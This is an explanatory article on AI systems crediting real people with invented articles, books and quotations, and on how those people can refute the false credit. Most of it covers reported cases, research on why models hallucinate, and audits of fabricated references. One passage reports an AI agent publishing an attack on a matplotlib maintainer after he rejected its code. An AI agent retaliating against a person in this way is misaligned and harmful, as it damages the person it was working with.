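# Fabricated works attributed to real people, and how far those people can refute them

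## What it means to be credited with a work you did not write

Fabricated attribution is the crediting of a work or passage to a real person who did not produce it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do this when answering an ordinary question. A user who asks for sources on a topic may get the title of an article, book or paper that does not exist, credited to a real writer. A user who asks what a politician thinks may get a quotation that the politician never said. Researchers call false content that a model presents as fact a hallucination. Most hallucinations, such as a wrong date, can be checked only by looking the fact up. With a fabricated attribution, the named author is usually alive to be asked as well, and ought to know whether the work is theirs.

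In 2023, The Guardian asked one of its reporters about an article that a researcher had come across under the reporter's byline, apparently from a few years earlier. The reporter could not remember writing it but had covered the subject and could have forgotten it, so the paper went looking. ChatGPT had made the article up. InsideHook's *ChatGPT Has Been Making Up Fake Articles by “The Guardian”* quotes Chris Moran, the paper's head of editorial innovation, who wrote that the article's existence "even seemed believable to the person who absolutely hadn't written it". MediaPost's *Fake 'Guardian' Article Attributed To ChatGPT, Publication Forms AI Working Group* reported that a student then asked the archive team about another missing article by a named journalist, and the team found no trace of that one either. Moran told Tobitt, in the Press Gazette interview *Generative AI and The Guardian*,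 that the invented headlines carried the names of journalists on the correct beats, and that staff searched the archives and even lists of deleted stories before concluding that the articles had never existed.

ChatGPT had produced only a reference here, so the reporter had no text to read and disown. The reporter knew only that the subject fitted and that they had no memory of writing the piece.

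### Four kinds of fabricated attribution

The Guardian articles were invented titles, meaning names of works that don't exist. (An invented title in the form of a citation is an invented reference.) Chatbots have also invented titles for Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking three chatbots without web search for the title of his doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek gave a title about algebraic methods in interactive machine learning, at Harvard, and Llama gave one about algorithms for learning and playing games, at MIT. All three titles and all three years were wrong, though each title was plausible for a machine learning theorist.

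In April 2026 The New York Times published an invented quotation from Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives. In the quotation, attributed to a March speech, Poilievre called members of parliament who had changed parties "turncoats" and told them to resign their seats. A reporter had used an AI tool, which returned a summary of Poilievre's views in the form of a quotation. The newspaper corrected the article on 1 May, more than two weeks after publication, according to Tobitt (2026) in *AI in journalism*, a running list of such incidents.

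Sometimes there is a full text, which may also imitate the named author's style. In June 2026, Science magazine published an article on how the heartbeat affects the way the brain processes information, under the name of Caroline Williams, an established freelance journalist in the United Kingdom. Williams had nothing to do with it. *Fake Caroline*, in Columbia Journalism Review, reports that a human impostor used her name and published clips to get the commission, and relied heavily on AI to write the article. The evidence of AI use comes from a detection program run on the pitch and the first draft.

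The last kind attributes real words to a source that never published them. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, gave ChatGPT's search tool 200 passages from news publications and asked where each came from. Its *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024) reports that the tool credited a passage from a reader's letter in the Orlando Sentinel to a Time article published ten days before the letter. Both pieces were real, but a Time journalist now appeared to have written a stranger's opinions. Other search tools make the same mistake. The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* found that DeepSeek gave the wrong source for 115 of 200 excerpts in tests from February 2025. This kind is the easiest to refute because the original can be found. The Tow Center chose passages that an ordinary web search would trace to their source within the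 first three results.

### Why the inventions resemble real work

A language model learns from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. Unless it has a search tool, it has no catalogue of publications to consult, only something more like a set of associations. One reporter's name occurs near stories on housing, in a certain newspaper, under headlines of a certain form, while a scholar's name occurs near particular co-authors and journals. When a user asks for the reporter's article on some housing question, the model builds a title one word or word-fragment at a time, and each choice depends on everything before it. If the real title occurred often enough in training, it is the most likely continuation. If it did not, the same associations make the most likely continuation a title that this reporter might well have written.

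Recall gives way to invention as works get more obscure. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced the details of computer science papers almost word for word once they had about 1,000 citations, and did much worse on less documented work. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, ran a related test, giving three models a paper's title and year and asking for its authors. For papers with two citations or fewer the answers were almost entirely wrong. (The models had no web search and no option to answer "I don't know", so this is not the error rate of a chatbot in ordinary use.)

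In a follow-up, they showed one of the models, GPT-4o, four complete author lists for each paper and asked it to pick the right one. The three wrong lists came from the same field. Even on the least-cited papers, it scored 79% after a correction for lucky guesses. The model had therefore stored the link between paper and authors, but too weakly to produce the names unaided. Accuracy dropped when a wrong list contained a real collaborator of the first author, though it stayed far above chance. This is roughly what one would expect if the model stores which researchers are associated with each other, since its mistakes would then tend to involve people connected to the real authors.

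None of this explains why a model produces a title at all when it could admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues have a two-part answer. The first part concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Divide all plausible strings into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. Now use the model as a judge. Show it a mixture, half valid strings and half random errors, and count a string as accepted if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Call the share of wrong verdicts $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid"). Then the probability $\text{err}$ that the model generates an error satisfies

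$$\text{err} \geq 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures miscalibration and is normally small after pretraining. A dissertation has one correct title and an enormous number of plausible wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is close to zero. If the model cannot tell the right title from the others, its verdicts are no better than coin flips, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ approaches one half, and the error rate approaches one. A related result puts the error rate for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, at no less than the share of those facts that occur exactly once in the training text. The headline of an old regional news story is probably that sort of fact.

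Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", and to some extent it does. But most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so even a guess with a one percent chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Familiar names make the problem worse, because a model that declines to name works by a complete unknown may answer when it recognises the name, even if it has no reliable information about what that person published.

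In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the names in invented references from scientific papers and, where they could, matched them to real researchers. Those researchers had 68.8% more publications than the authors named in comparable genuine references. Some of the names belong to nobody, since models also invent people. Among real people, prolific researchers are more likely to be credited with invented work, and they are also the least able to recall everything they have written.

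In a fabricated reference, often each part is plausible and only the combination is false. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes real-sounding surnames from the right field recombined into new author lists, real journals paired with titles they never published, and titles that come close to paraphrasing an existing paper. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found the same pattern, but cautions that people can make some of these mistakes without a chatbot, by writing references from memory or importing bad entries into their reference software. The look of a reference is therefore not enough to show that a chatbot made it up.

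### The named author and the subject

Fabricated attribution can harm both the named author and the subject, the person the fabricated work makes claims about. In the Poilievre quotation, Poilievre is the named author and the members of parliament who changed parties are the subjects. Futurism reported another case from 2023, in which a journalist contacted Kate Crawford, an AI researcher, because ChatGPT had listed Crawford among the leading critics of the podcaster Lex Fridman. ChatGPT had also supplied supporting links and citations, all of which Crawford said were fabricated. They falsely portrayed Crawford as a public critic and Fridman as the target of that criticism.

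Fridman could have disputed the content of the criticism, but had no way of knowing whether Crawford had made it. Crawford knew, or was at least in the best position to know. Someone who wants to show that an attack on them is fabricated therefore needs the named author to deny making it, and that denial may be as uncertain as the Guardian reporter's.

A false credit can harm the person named as the author even when it doesn't harm the people the work describes. The article falsely credited to Caroline Williams was accurate, so the people it described had little to complain about. But Williams still had to wonder how many editors who had dealt with the impostor had decided never to commission her.

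### Three ways to deny it

A named author can say, "I would never say that." This argument from character works well against a clumsy forgery, such as one in which a lifelong pacifist calls for war. A language model tends not to make that sort of mistake, for the reasons above. The false quotation in the Times was a summary of Poilievre's views. The genuine remark that replaced it, from a speech in April, also attacked members who switch parties, but it proposed letting constituents petition to remove them rather than telling them to resign at once. Still, a reader who knew Poilievre's politics would have had no reason to doubt the false version. Poilievre could object to the wording, but he would need a transcript to settle the dispute.

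The less a person has written, the stronger "I do not remember it" is as evidence that a work was invented. Suppose, for illustration, that a busy reporter fails to remember one in four of their own old articles and nine in ten invented ones. Failing to remember an article is then 3.6 times as likely if it is invented. Someone who began at even odds should move to about 78% in favour of invention, which is useful evidence but not enough to justify a flat public denial. A novelist with three books can deny a fourth much more confidently, because the chance of having forgotten it is practically zero. The calculation also depends on the nine-in-ten figure. If a plausible title can prompt people to "remember" work they never did, fewer people will draw a blank on invented works, and a hesitant "perhaps I did" is weaker evidence of authorship than it seems. Memory experiments would have to establish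 how often this happens.

That leaves "it is in no record", which rests on an archive search, meaning a search of the records where the work would appear if it existed. One copy proves that a work exists, but a failed search proves only that the work is not in the places searched. To conclude that it never existed, one must also know that the record is complete. The Guardian could come close to showing this, because any article it published must have passed through its own systems, and its staff checked the deletions as well as the archive. Had they not checked the deletions, a sceptic could say that the paper had quietly withdrawn the piece, and Moran did worry that invented articles would feed theories about the "mysterious removal" of stories on sensitive subjects. The named author often cannot make this check alone, since a former freelance, for example, has no access to a newspaper's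 list of deleted stories.

Scholarly publishing has no single archive of that sort, and its databases have gaps. Zhao and colleagues first failed to find 4.9% of the references they looked up in two large databases. The figure fell to 2.33% when they excluded items that were not academic works, and to 1.54% when they extracted the titles more carefully, all before they searched Google Scholar. Some references remained unmatched even after that search, and a steady share of these dated from before ChatGPT. They therefore do not label any single unmatched reference an invention, and count only the rise above the earlier level. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, added a live web search because a recent paper can look fabricated when the database has not indexed it yet.

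Invented spoken remarks are even harder to refute than invented writings. The false Poilievre quotation named a particular speech, which someone could check. But nobody keeps a complete record of what a politician has said in corridors and on doorsteps, so a quotation with no date or place leaves nothing definite to search.

A record can also contain the false attribution. Anyone who searched Science's website in July 2026 would have found the heartbeat article under Caroline Williams's name, which would have counted against her. Williams needed evidence of how the article got there. That evidence was in the magazine's correspondence, because its editors and the people interviewed for the piece had dealt with the impostor only by email.

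## How named authors responded in reported cases

Caroline Williams had no reason to doubt her memory, because a journalist would remember writing a feature for Science that had supposedly appeared only weeks earlier. Many false credits are for something smaller or older, such as a two-sentence quotation or an article from years ago. Reporters have asked some of the people credited with such things whether they recognised them, and other people have written about their own cases. Their answers range from "never said that" to "I certainly hope not".

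### Flat denials

In May 2026 Steven Rosenbaum, who runs a media nonprofit, published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects what people believe. Five days later a New York Times reporter asked him where he had found a quotation credited to an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. An unnamed researcher cannot deny a quotation, but Rosenbaum had also quoted people by name, and the newspaper contacted several of them.

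A chapter on AI lies in Rosenbaum's book credited the technology journalist Kara Swisher with a passage comparing a language model to a mirror, polished on the surface and empty behind it. According to The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, Swisher replied that she "never said that" and joked about how stuffy ChatGPT had made her sound. Rosenbaum also credited two quotations to *How Emotions Are Made*, by the Northeastern University psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who said that they "don't appear in the book and they are also wrong".

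Anyone with a copy of the book can check the first half of that answer, but checking the second half requires knowing Barrett's theory. One quotation began "Emotions aren't just reactions to truth", but Barrett does not think that emotions are reactions. The other described young people integrating "emotional and social signals", whereas in Barrett's view there are only signals, to which the brain gives an emotional or social meaning. This is a strong form of the argument from character. Most readers would have found both sentences unremarkable for a psychologist, and only someone who knew the theory could see that Barrett could hardly have written them.

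Rosenbaum conceded the next evening that the book had "a handful of improperly attributed or synthetic quotes". He had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, as the acknowledgments disclosed. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) later counted 26 quotations that did not hold up, in a book with more than 400 citations. The manuscript had gone through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. By his account, editors easily caught crude errors, such as dead links, but missed some that read smoothly. He also believes that an AI tool altered some quotations during editing to improve them. If so, a few of the 26 may be altered versions of real quotations.

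Scott Shambaugh, who had seen the quotations attributed to him, denied them just as flatly. He helps maintain matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. In February 2026 he rejected a code contribution from an AI agent, a program that can act online without step-by-step human direction, and the agent published an article attacking him. Shambaugh described this on his blog. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then ran a story with several quotations attributed to the blog post. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh wrote that the quotations "were not written by me, never existed". One had him warning that agents "can research individuals, generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale".

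Shambaugh had written the original post only days before, so he could hardly have forgotten it, and anyone could compare it with the article. The only weakness in this evidence was that he could edit his own blog. A commenter under the post considered whether he had done so after Ars Technica copied from it, but the site's admission ruled that out. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that the story appeared on 13 February and that by 15 February an editor's note had replaced it, acknowledging "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool".

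Shambaugh was right that the words were not his, but he seems to have been wrong about where they came from. His blog blocks AI programs from collecting its text, so he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made something up. The reporter, Benj Edwards, gave a different explanation, which Tobitt quotes. He said he had tried an AI tool for extracting quotations, but it would not process the post because the post described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase in his notes that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words. A named author can often say whether a quotation is genuine but usually cannot know how a false one was made, so a wrong guess about its origin is no reason to doubt the denial.

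Novelists can deny fabricated works most easily. On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times published a summer reading list of 15 books, and PEN America, the writers' organisation, counted ten that did not exist. The supposed authors were all real, including Isabel Allende, Percival Everett and Maggie O'Farrell. A freelance writer had used AI to produce the list for King Features, which sells ready-made content to newspapers, and The Philadelphia Inquirer had carried it a few days earlier. Each invented novel came with a description. Fortune (2025) mentions *Nightshade Market* by Min Jin Lee, supposedly about Seoul's underground economy, and *The Last Algorithm* by Andy Weir, in which a programmer discovers a conscious AI. Both are plausible, since Lee's best-known novel follows a Korean family and Weir writes thrillers built around science.

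Nobody at either newspaper seems to have caught the fabricated titles before the list ran. According to NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*, the outcry began when a social media user posted a photograph of the page. Lee wrote that she had not written "and will not be writing" the novel credited to her, and Rebecca Makkai said, "I did not write a book called Boiling Point." Both would have known this without looking anything up.

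The same newspaper supplement quoted a food anthropologist at Cornell University whose name, PEN America notes, is not in the university's staff directory. If she was also invented, nobody could deny the quotation, as with the DARPA researcher, and only a search could expose it.

An alibi can also support a flat denial. In September 2026 Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter at The Plain Dealer in Cleveland, found that the newspaper's website had put her byline on a story published during her honeymoon. She posted that she had not written or reviewed "a word of it" and that it did not draw on her past reporting. The website said her name had been added in error, removed it, and credited the story to a desk that uses AI tools to help produce articles. It is unclear whether a person or a program added her name, so this may have been a clerical mistake.

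### Denials after checking

Josh Blackman, a law professor, received an email from another professor asking whether he had written "The Most Dangerous Man On the Supreme Court". A student had cited it in a paper as a Charleston Law Review article, with a year, volume and page numbers. Blackman writes in *Hallucinating Josh Blackman* that he had not written it. He had never published in that journal, and he wasn't sure who the most dangerous person on the court would have been in 2017. He then "double checked" whether he had published something under that title in another journal and found that he had not.

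The check makes sense given what he was likely to remember. A scholar knows which journals have published them better than they know every title they have ever used, and a title can change between draft and print. A mistake would also have hurt someone else. The other professor wanted the denial as evidence in a misconduct complaint against the student, who apparently had used a chatbot. Had Blackman forgotten a real article, he would have helped to convict a student of citing a fake. (The student had also cited a book on the Supreme Court and cinema by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, which Blackman thought it safe to say she had not published.)

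Mark Sableman, a US media lawyer, was less certain at first. He learned from a Google Alert, an automatic email about new web pages that match a search, that an article about a celebrity libel case had quoted him. That was quite likely, since he has handled many libel cases and written a lot about libel. The quotation cited a piece called "Truth or Consequences: Avoiding Defamation in the Digital Age". Sableman (2026), in *AI Hallucinated Me. If You Are a Writer, It May Hallucinate You*, says that he did not recall writing it but "wondered for a moment" if the claim had some basis. The title looked like a link, but no page opened when he clicked on it, and he found no link in the page's source code.

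The missing link settled the matter for Sableman, but it proves little, because people often cite real articles without linking to them. The quotation's content was better evidence. It misstated a basic rule of libel law about which facts a publisher must check further, and a libel specialist is unlikely to have made that mistake in print. The rest of the page also looked untrustworthy, since it was covered in advertisements and the biography of its supposed author, George Daniel, called him Richard.

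Robert Kelchen, who studies higher education, talks to reporters often, and weeks or months can pass before his quotations appear. In *Academics, Beware Fake Quotes!*, he admits that he sometimes forgets what he said by then. So when an alert showed him a quotation attributed to him in a publication called Town and Tourist, he could not simply deny it from memory. He first noticed that the article placed him at Seton Hall University, which he had left three years earlier. The wording also did not sound quite like him, because he has argued that student debt is a nuanced issue and not a crisis across the board.

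Neither clue settled whether the quotation was real, because reporters sometimes get affiliations wrong and an old interview could have resurfaced. Kelchen knew that disreputable sites often copy genuine news stories, so he searched for the quotation's wording to see whether it came from a real article, and found nothing. He learned little about the publication and found no other trace of the article's author. He then checked the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and found that the site had added its education section within the past week. The section contained only this article. The author's biography implied a doctorate from a college that awards only master's degrees. Kelchen concluded that the article was probably AI-written fraud.

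Kelchen found mostly evidence about the publisher rather than about his own past. Checking the publisher is useful for anyone who gives many interviews, because a sham publication tends to leave traces. But this works only against sham publications, so it would not have helped Shambaugh or Swisher, whose false quotations appeared in a respected news outlet and in a professionally edited book.

Emily Bell directs the Tow Center, whose staff began using an AI agent in late 2025 to sort alerts about the centre's work. *When the Pink-Slime Researchers Become the Pink Slime* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) reports that the agent found several obscure websites quoting a "Dr. Emily Bell" on the launch of Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopedia. Bell had said none of it and has no doctorate. One of the articles carried the byline of John Anderson, a real journalist with no connection to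 the site.

The next false quotation came from a much more reputable source. Peter Vandermeersch had edited the Dutch newspaper NRC and run the Irish branch of its owner, Mediahuis, which then made him a fellow in journalism and society. In a newsletter he quoted Bell as saying that the next frontier of journalism was "not immersive technology, but immersive understanding". The Dutch freelance journalist Menno van den Bos could not find the quotation and contacted the Tow Center. NRC then asked Bell whether she had said it. According to The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026), she answered, "I certainly hope not, because it makes me sound like an idiot".

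Bell's first response was closer to a hope than a denial. She co-hosts a podcast and often speaks in public, so she searched for the quotation. In CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), she describes spending "many minutes" on the search. Google's AI-written search summary pointed her to someone else's speech, which quoted her on another subject. She still gave only a qualified denial, writing that the words did not come from her podcast and that, "as far as I can tell", she had not used them in any other setting.

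Van den Bos's check of the whole newsletter gave Bell better support than her own search. In one write-up of a special issue of CJR, Vandermeersch had quoted eight commentators, but van den Bos could not find any of the quotations in the issue or anywhere else. Of the newsletter's 53 posts, 15 contained false quotations, a count that DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026) also gives. *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that these posts held "dozens" of false quotations, and that seven of the people quoted confirmed to NRC that they had never said the words. One "as far as I can tell" is weak evidence alone, but it is much stronger when other people also deny their quotations and the cited sources do not contain them.

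In all three cases, the invented quotation was also closer to what people generally believe about a subject than to what the specialist believes. The quotation attributed to Barrett appeared to treat emotional signals as a natural category, and Sableman noted that a lay person might well believe the legal error credited to him. The one attributed to Kelchen did not fit his more qualified view of student debt. This pattern may well be common, since a model learns the usual opinion from far more text than it learns any one scholar's departures from it. If so, people with unusual views would find it easier to disown a quotation than people who agree with their field. But specialists are also more likely to write about a false quotation when it annoys them, so three cases are weak evidence.

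### Real words and borrowed ideas

Rosenbaum quoted Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, in *The Future of Truth* and cited her book *Artificial Unintelligence*. The words do not appear in that book, but Broussard could not have flatly denied saying them, because she had said them in a 2023 interview with the radio programme Marketplace Tech. She told The New York Times that the quotation looked like "either an AI hallucination or a misattributed quote".

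If Broussard had searched the book, found nothing and announced that the quotation was a fabrication, she would have been right that it wasn't in the book but wrong that she had never said it. Anyone who then found the recording could have accused her of disowning her own words, and might have doubted her next denial, however justified. A safe denial has to distinguish "this is not in the work you cite" from "I never said this". A person can confirm the first by checking one book, but confirming the second would mean checking everything they have ever said in public, which is why it helped that Broussard could identify where she had made the remark.

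Rosenbaum quoted Lee McIntyre, a philosopher at Boston University, as calling attacks on truth "a form of ideological supremacy", in which people use falsehood "not to misinform, but to displace truth as a societal value". The first phrase was accurate. McIntyre said that he had not said the second verbatim and had "never, to my knowledge" used it, and that the words "societal value" looked "wonky" to him. But he described the ideas in the quotations as "concordant with my work", and thought that someone could fairly have written the sentence about his work without quotation marks.

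The view was not alien to McIntyre, so he could object only to the wording, which is probably what people remember least reliably about their own work. Only half of the quotation was invented, so anyone checking it would have found the other half in a real source and might have stopped there.

Vandermeersch's defence relied on the same difference between wording and view. He said that he had trusted AI summaries and had wrongly put words into people's mouths "when I should have presented them as paraphrases". The Irish Times pointed out that either the tools returned invented direct speech and he failed to check it, or they returned summaries and he added the quotation marks himself. In the second case, the people quoted might have held roughly the views he gave them, as McIntyre did. Bell rejects this in her own case, arguing that there was nothing to paraphrase because Van den Bos found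 no original for the quotations.

Both may be right about different quotations. A summary can contain a distorted version of one real remark and an invented one, and Vandermeersch says only that in "some cases" the words reflected his interpretation. The distinction affects what the person quoted can honestly deny. If a tool has compressed their views into a false quotation, they can deny the words but may have to accept the opinion, which is all many readers will care about.

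When the sports journalist Jemele Hill told people that a quotation they were angry about was fake, some replied, "maybe you didn't say it, but it sounds like something you would say", according to Awful Announcing, a site that covers sports media. It is unclear whether AI produced the quotations in her case, but the reply would work equally well against someone denying an AI-made quotation. It reverses the argument from character by treating the plausibility of the words as evidence against the person denying them.

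### Harm and repair

Most of the harm the named authors documented was modest. Bell and Kelchen lost time. Barrett and Kelchen had to disown statements that conflicted with their published views, while Swisher and Bell mainly objected to how the words made them sound. PEN America regretted the missed chance to recommend books the novelists had actually written. Shambaugh complained about the permanent record. Within days of an AI agent publishing an attack on him, a major news site had published false statements in his name, and he worried about what other agents searching for him would find.

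Sableman had the most to lose, because a media lawyer who misstates basic libel law looks incompetent, and the article introduced him as a "nationally recognized media attorney" just before the error. He wrote about harm the quotation could have caused, particularly if it had stayed online and spread to search engines and other AI-written pages, but did not report losing a client. The Tow Center was also worried about possible harm from the invented Dr. Bell. It had no reason to think that many people visited the sites, but feared what would happen if one article spread widely.

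None of the named authors reported losing a job, a contract or a sale. The recorded career damage was to people who published the fabrications. Ars Technica's owner fired Edwards, Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch, King Features dropped the writer of the reading list, and organisers cancelled events for Rosenbaum's book. The difference is partly because employers announce suspensions, while lost commissions of the kind Williams worried about go unannounced.

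Publishers with a reputation to protect repaired the damage fastest. Ars Technica removed the article, apologised to Shambaugh and, as Tobitt reports, reviewed the reporter's recent work. It also changed its rules so that reporters may no longer use AI tools to extract or summarise material that they then attribute to a named source. The Sun-Times removed the reading list from its electronic edition and brought outside content under its own editorial standards. Rosenbaum promised corrections, and he confirmed the wording with Swisher and quotes her correctly in the new edition, but copies already sold remain uncorrected.

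Vandermeersch discovered late in 2025 that two of his articles contained AI-generated quotations, but he left them uncorrected. He admitted the problem publicly only in March 2026, after an NRC journalist told him the quotations could not be verified, according to The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI*. Apparently nobody had told the people misquoted about the quotations, so they could not have asked for a correction before then. Some of the newsletter posts had also run as articles in the Sunday Independent and the Belfast Telegraph, and both newspapers took them down.

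Clickbait sites are harder to deal with. Sableman's law partners tracked down the publisher and got the quotation removed, though the misleading article around it stayed up. The site also credited him with a second invented quotation, which was closer to his actual writings. The publisher refused to remove it until the lawyers pressed harder and invoked his rights under UK data protection law. Few writers have a law firm to do this for them. Kelchen found no contact details on Town and Tourist and decided that such an obscure site was "not a huge deal". He advised other academics to set up an alert for their own name, and to search for it regularly because alerts miss some sites.

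In the Rosenbaum, Vandermeersch, Ars Technica and Sun-Times cases, whoever had produced or published the false material soon admitted it, so readers did not have to take Swisher's or Lee's word for it. The admissions came because the people quoted denied the words and nobody could produce a source. Sableman and Kelchen got no admission and had to persuade readers with evidence they collected themselves.

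### How many were unsure

The first responses of twelve people in these cases are on record. Sableman and Bell acknowledged that the words might be theirs, though Sableman's doubt lasted only a moment. Three others were careful but expressed no real doubt: Blackman double-checked after denying the article, Kelchen investigated because he knows he forgets interviews, and McIntyre added "to my knowledge". Broussard recognised her own words. The other six, Swisher, Barrett, Shambaugh, Lee, Makkai and Durbin, denied the attribution outright. The Guardian reporter would be a third person in real doubt.

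Two of the twelve were uncertain, but that is not an estimate of how often people are. Most of the twelve are prominent people with good records. Barrett could point to a book and Shambaugh to a blog post, and a novelist's publications are public knowledge. Someone who gave dozens of talks to local groups in the 1990s has no comparable record. People also choose what to publish about themselves, and a firm "never" makes a better quotation in a news story than "I would have to look". The New York Times published answers from four people about *The Future of Truth*, while Rosenbaum eventually found 26 bad quotations. NRC collected seven denials but gave no count of people who could not say.

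Each of these cases became a story because somebody established that the credit was false, so the cases cannot show how often people misremember and accept invented work as their own. If one in ten people shown an invented quotation accepted it, they would not complain, no newspaper would print a correction, and the quotation would pass as genuine. The cases are almost as poor a guide to how often people deny something they really did say. Broussard avoided that mistake, but her case shows how it could happen.

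These cases also don't show how many fabrications have gone unnoticed. Bell's staff found the false quotations about Grokipedia because they had set up their alert system less than a week before the encyclopedia launched. Blackman learned of the article attributed to him only because a professor asked about it. Invented quotations appeared in Vandermeersch's newsletter over about five months, in posts that journalists and media executives had good reason to read. They came to light when a freelance journalist searched for the source of each quotation in the published text, without waiting for any of the people quoted to object.

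## Counts of invented references and how they spread

Menno van den Bos checked one newsletter by hand. Scholarly references are easier to check in bulk, because they follow a regular form and a program can look up each title in a database. Several teams published such checks in 2026, mostly counting papers that contain invented references. Only one tested on a large scale whether the names in those references belong to real people.

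### How many papers contain invented references

Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, describe an analysis by Nature's news team and Grounded AI, a company that sells a citation-checking tool. Grounded AI took a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, spread evenly over five large publishers. Its tool searched for each reference in databases and on the web, then gave each publication a risk score based on how many references had serious faults and how closely those faults resembled the ones in 20,000 papers the company had generated with AI models. The journalists checked the 100 riskiest publications by hand. Of these, 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist, 22 had only genuine references, and 13 remained unclear, partly because some cited regional journals in languages other than English.

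More than a fifth of the tool's strongest alarms were therefore false. Nature extrapolated from the 65 confirmed cases to more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025. This estimate assumes the five publishers are typical, but they probably do better than small publishers, which have fewer people to check references. The journalists also did not check a few hundred other publications that the tool marked as somewhat risky. The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, although a reference that nobody can find did not necessarily come from a chatbot.

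Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and three preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review. They estimated the number of invented references by counting only the rise in unmatched references since before ChatGPT. By August 2025 this rise amounted to between 0.21% and 0.39% of references in three of the collections, and 1.91% on SSRN, a preprint server for social science and law. Most of the affected papers had only a few invented references among many genuine ones. If the trend held until December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate this estimate, but the rise was steeper in fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing, which supports it.

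The lowest rate comes from a letter to The Lancet by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, who audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. Retraction Watch, a news site about withdrawn and faulty papers, reports in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that of the 97.1 million references the team could check, it judged 4,406, or about one in 22,000, to be fabricated. The team used AI to separate fabrications from harmless differences such as abbreviated titles, and tested this step on 500 records. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, said the letter left out considerable detail about its methods.

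Two audits of conferences relied more on human checking. In one, Sakai and colleagues compared the references in 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences with databases, then checked the suspicious ones by hand. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that they found 295 papers with invented references, almost all from 2025.

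Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, set the strictest standard. They started with 113,588 references from papers on computing education, narrowed these to 464 candidates and searched for each by hand. They counted a reference as invented only if repeated searches failed and they could show that some of its details were false, such as an impossible page range. In papers from the field's Technical Symposium, they confirmed 3 invented references in 2025 and 17 in 2026. This rule makes false positives unlikely, but their method excluded some invented references. Among references that matched nothing in the publisher's library, they examined only those that appeared to cite a computing education venue, so they would have missed an invented psychology article.

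They also found that a database can be unreliable for checking references. In 828 references, the authors' names seemed to disagree with the publisher's records, but in 229 of these the printed paper was correct and the records were wrong.

| Audit | Publications | Share with at least one invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, 2025 | About 1.6% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language-technology conferences, 2025 | 2.59% (0.28% in 2024) |
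| Denny and colleagues | Computing education symposium, 2026 | 2.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Four collections, to August 2025 | Up 2 to 23 percentage points since before ChatGPT |
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers, 2025 | 0.22% (0.36% in early 2026) |

The Lancet figure for 2025 is roughly a tenth of the others. A commenter under the Retraction Watch story suggested that this is because the audit covered only references with a working identifier, such as a DOI, the permanent code that publishers assign to an article. Chatbots often invent the DOI along with the title, so many fakes would have been among the references that Topaz's team left out. This explanation is plausible, and it would make 0.22% a minimum. The other figures may be close to each other partly by luck, since computing researchers use AI more than most researchers do and Nature's sample covered all subjects.

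Outside journals and conferences, the evidence consists of single cases. Retraction Watch reported that a World Bank paper about obesity trends had at least 14 fake references. Zhao and colleagues expect fake references to be a worse problem in government reports, legal filings and journalism than in science, because nothing like a citation index exists for those documents, but they did not measure this.

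### How often the names belong to real people

Zhao and colleagues matched names in arXiv references to real researchers, accepting a match only if the citing paper was close to the researcher's field. This reduces confusion between people with the same name. Names in invented references were 22.2% less likely to match than names in genuine ones. If 90% of names in genuine references matched, for example, about 70% of names in invented references would too. Invented references therefore probably credit real people often, though the exact share depends on the match rate for genuine references.

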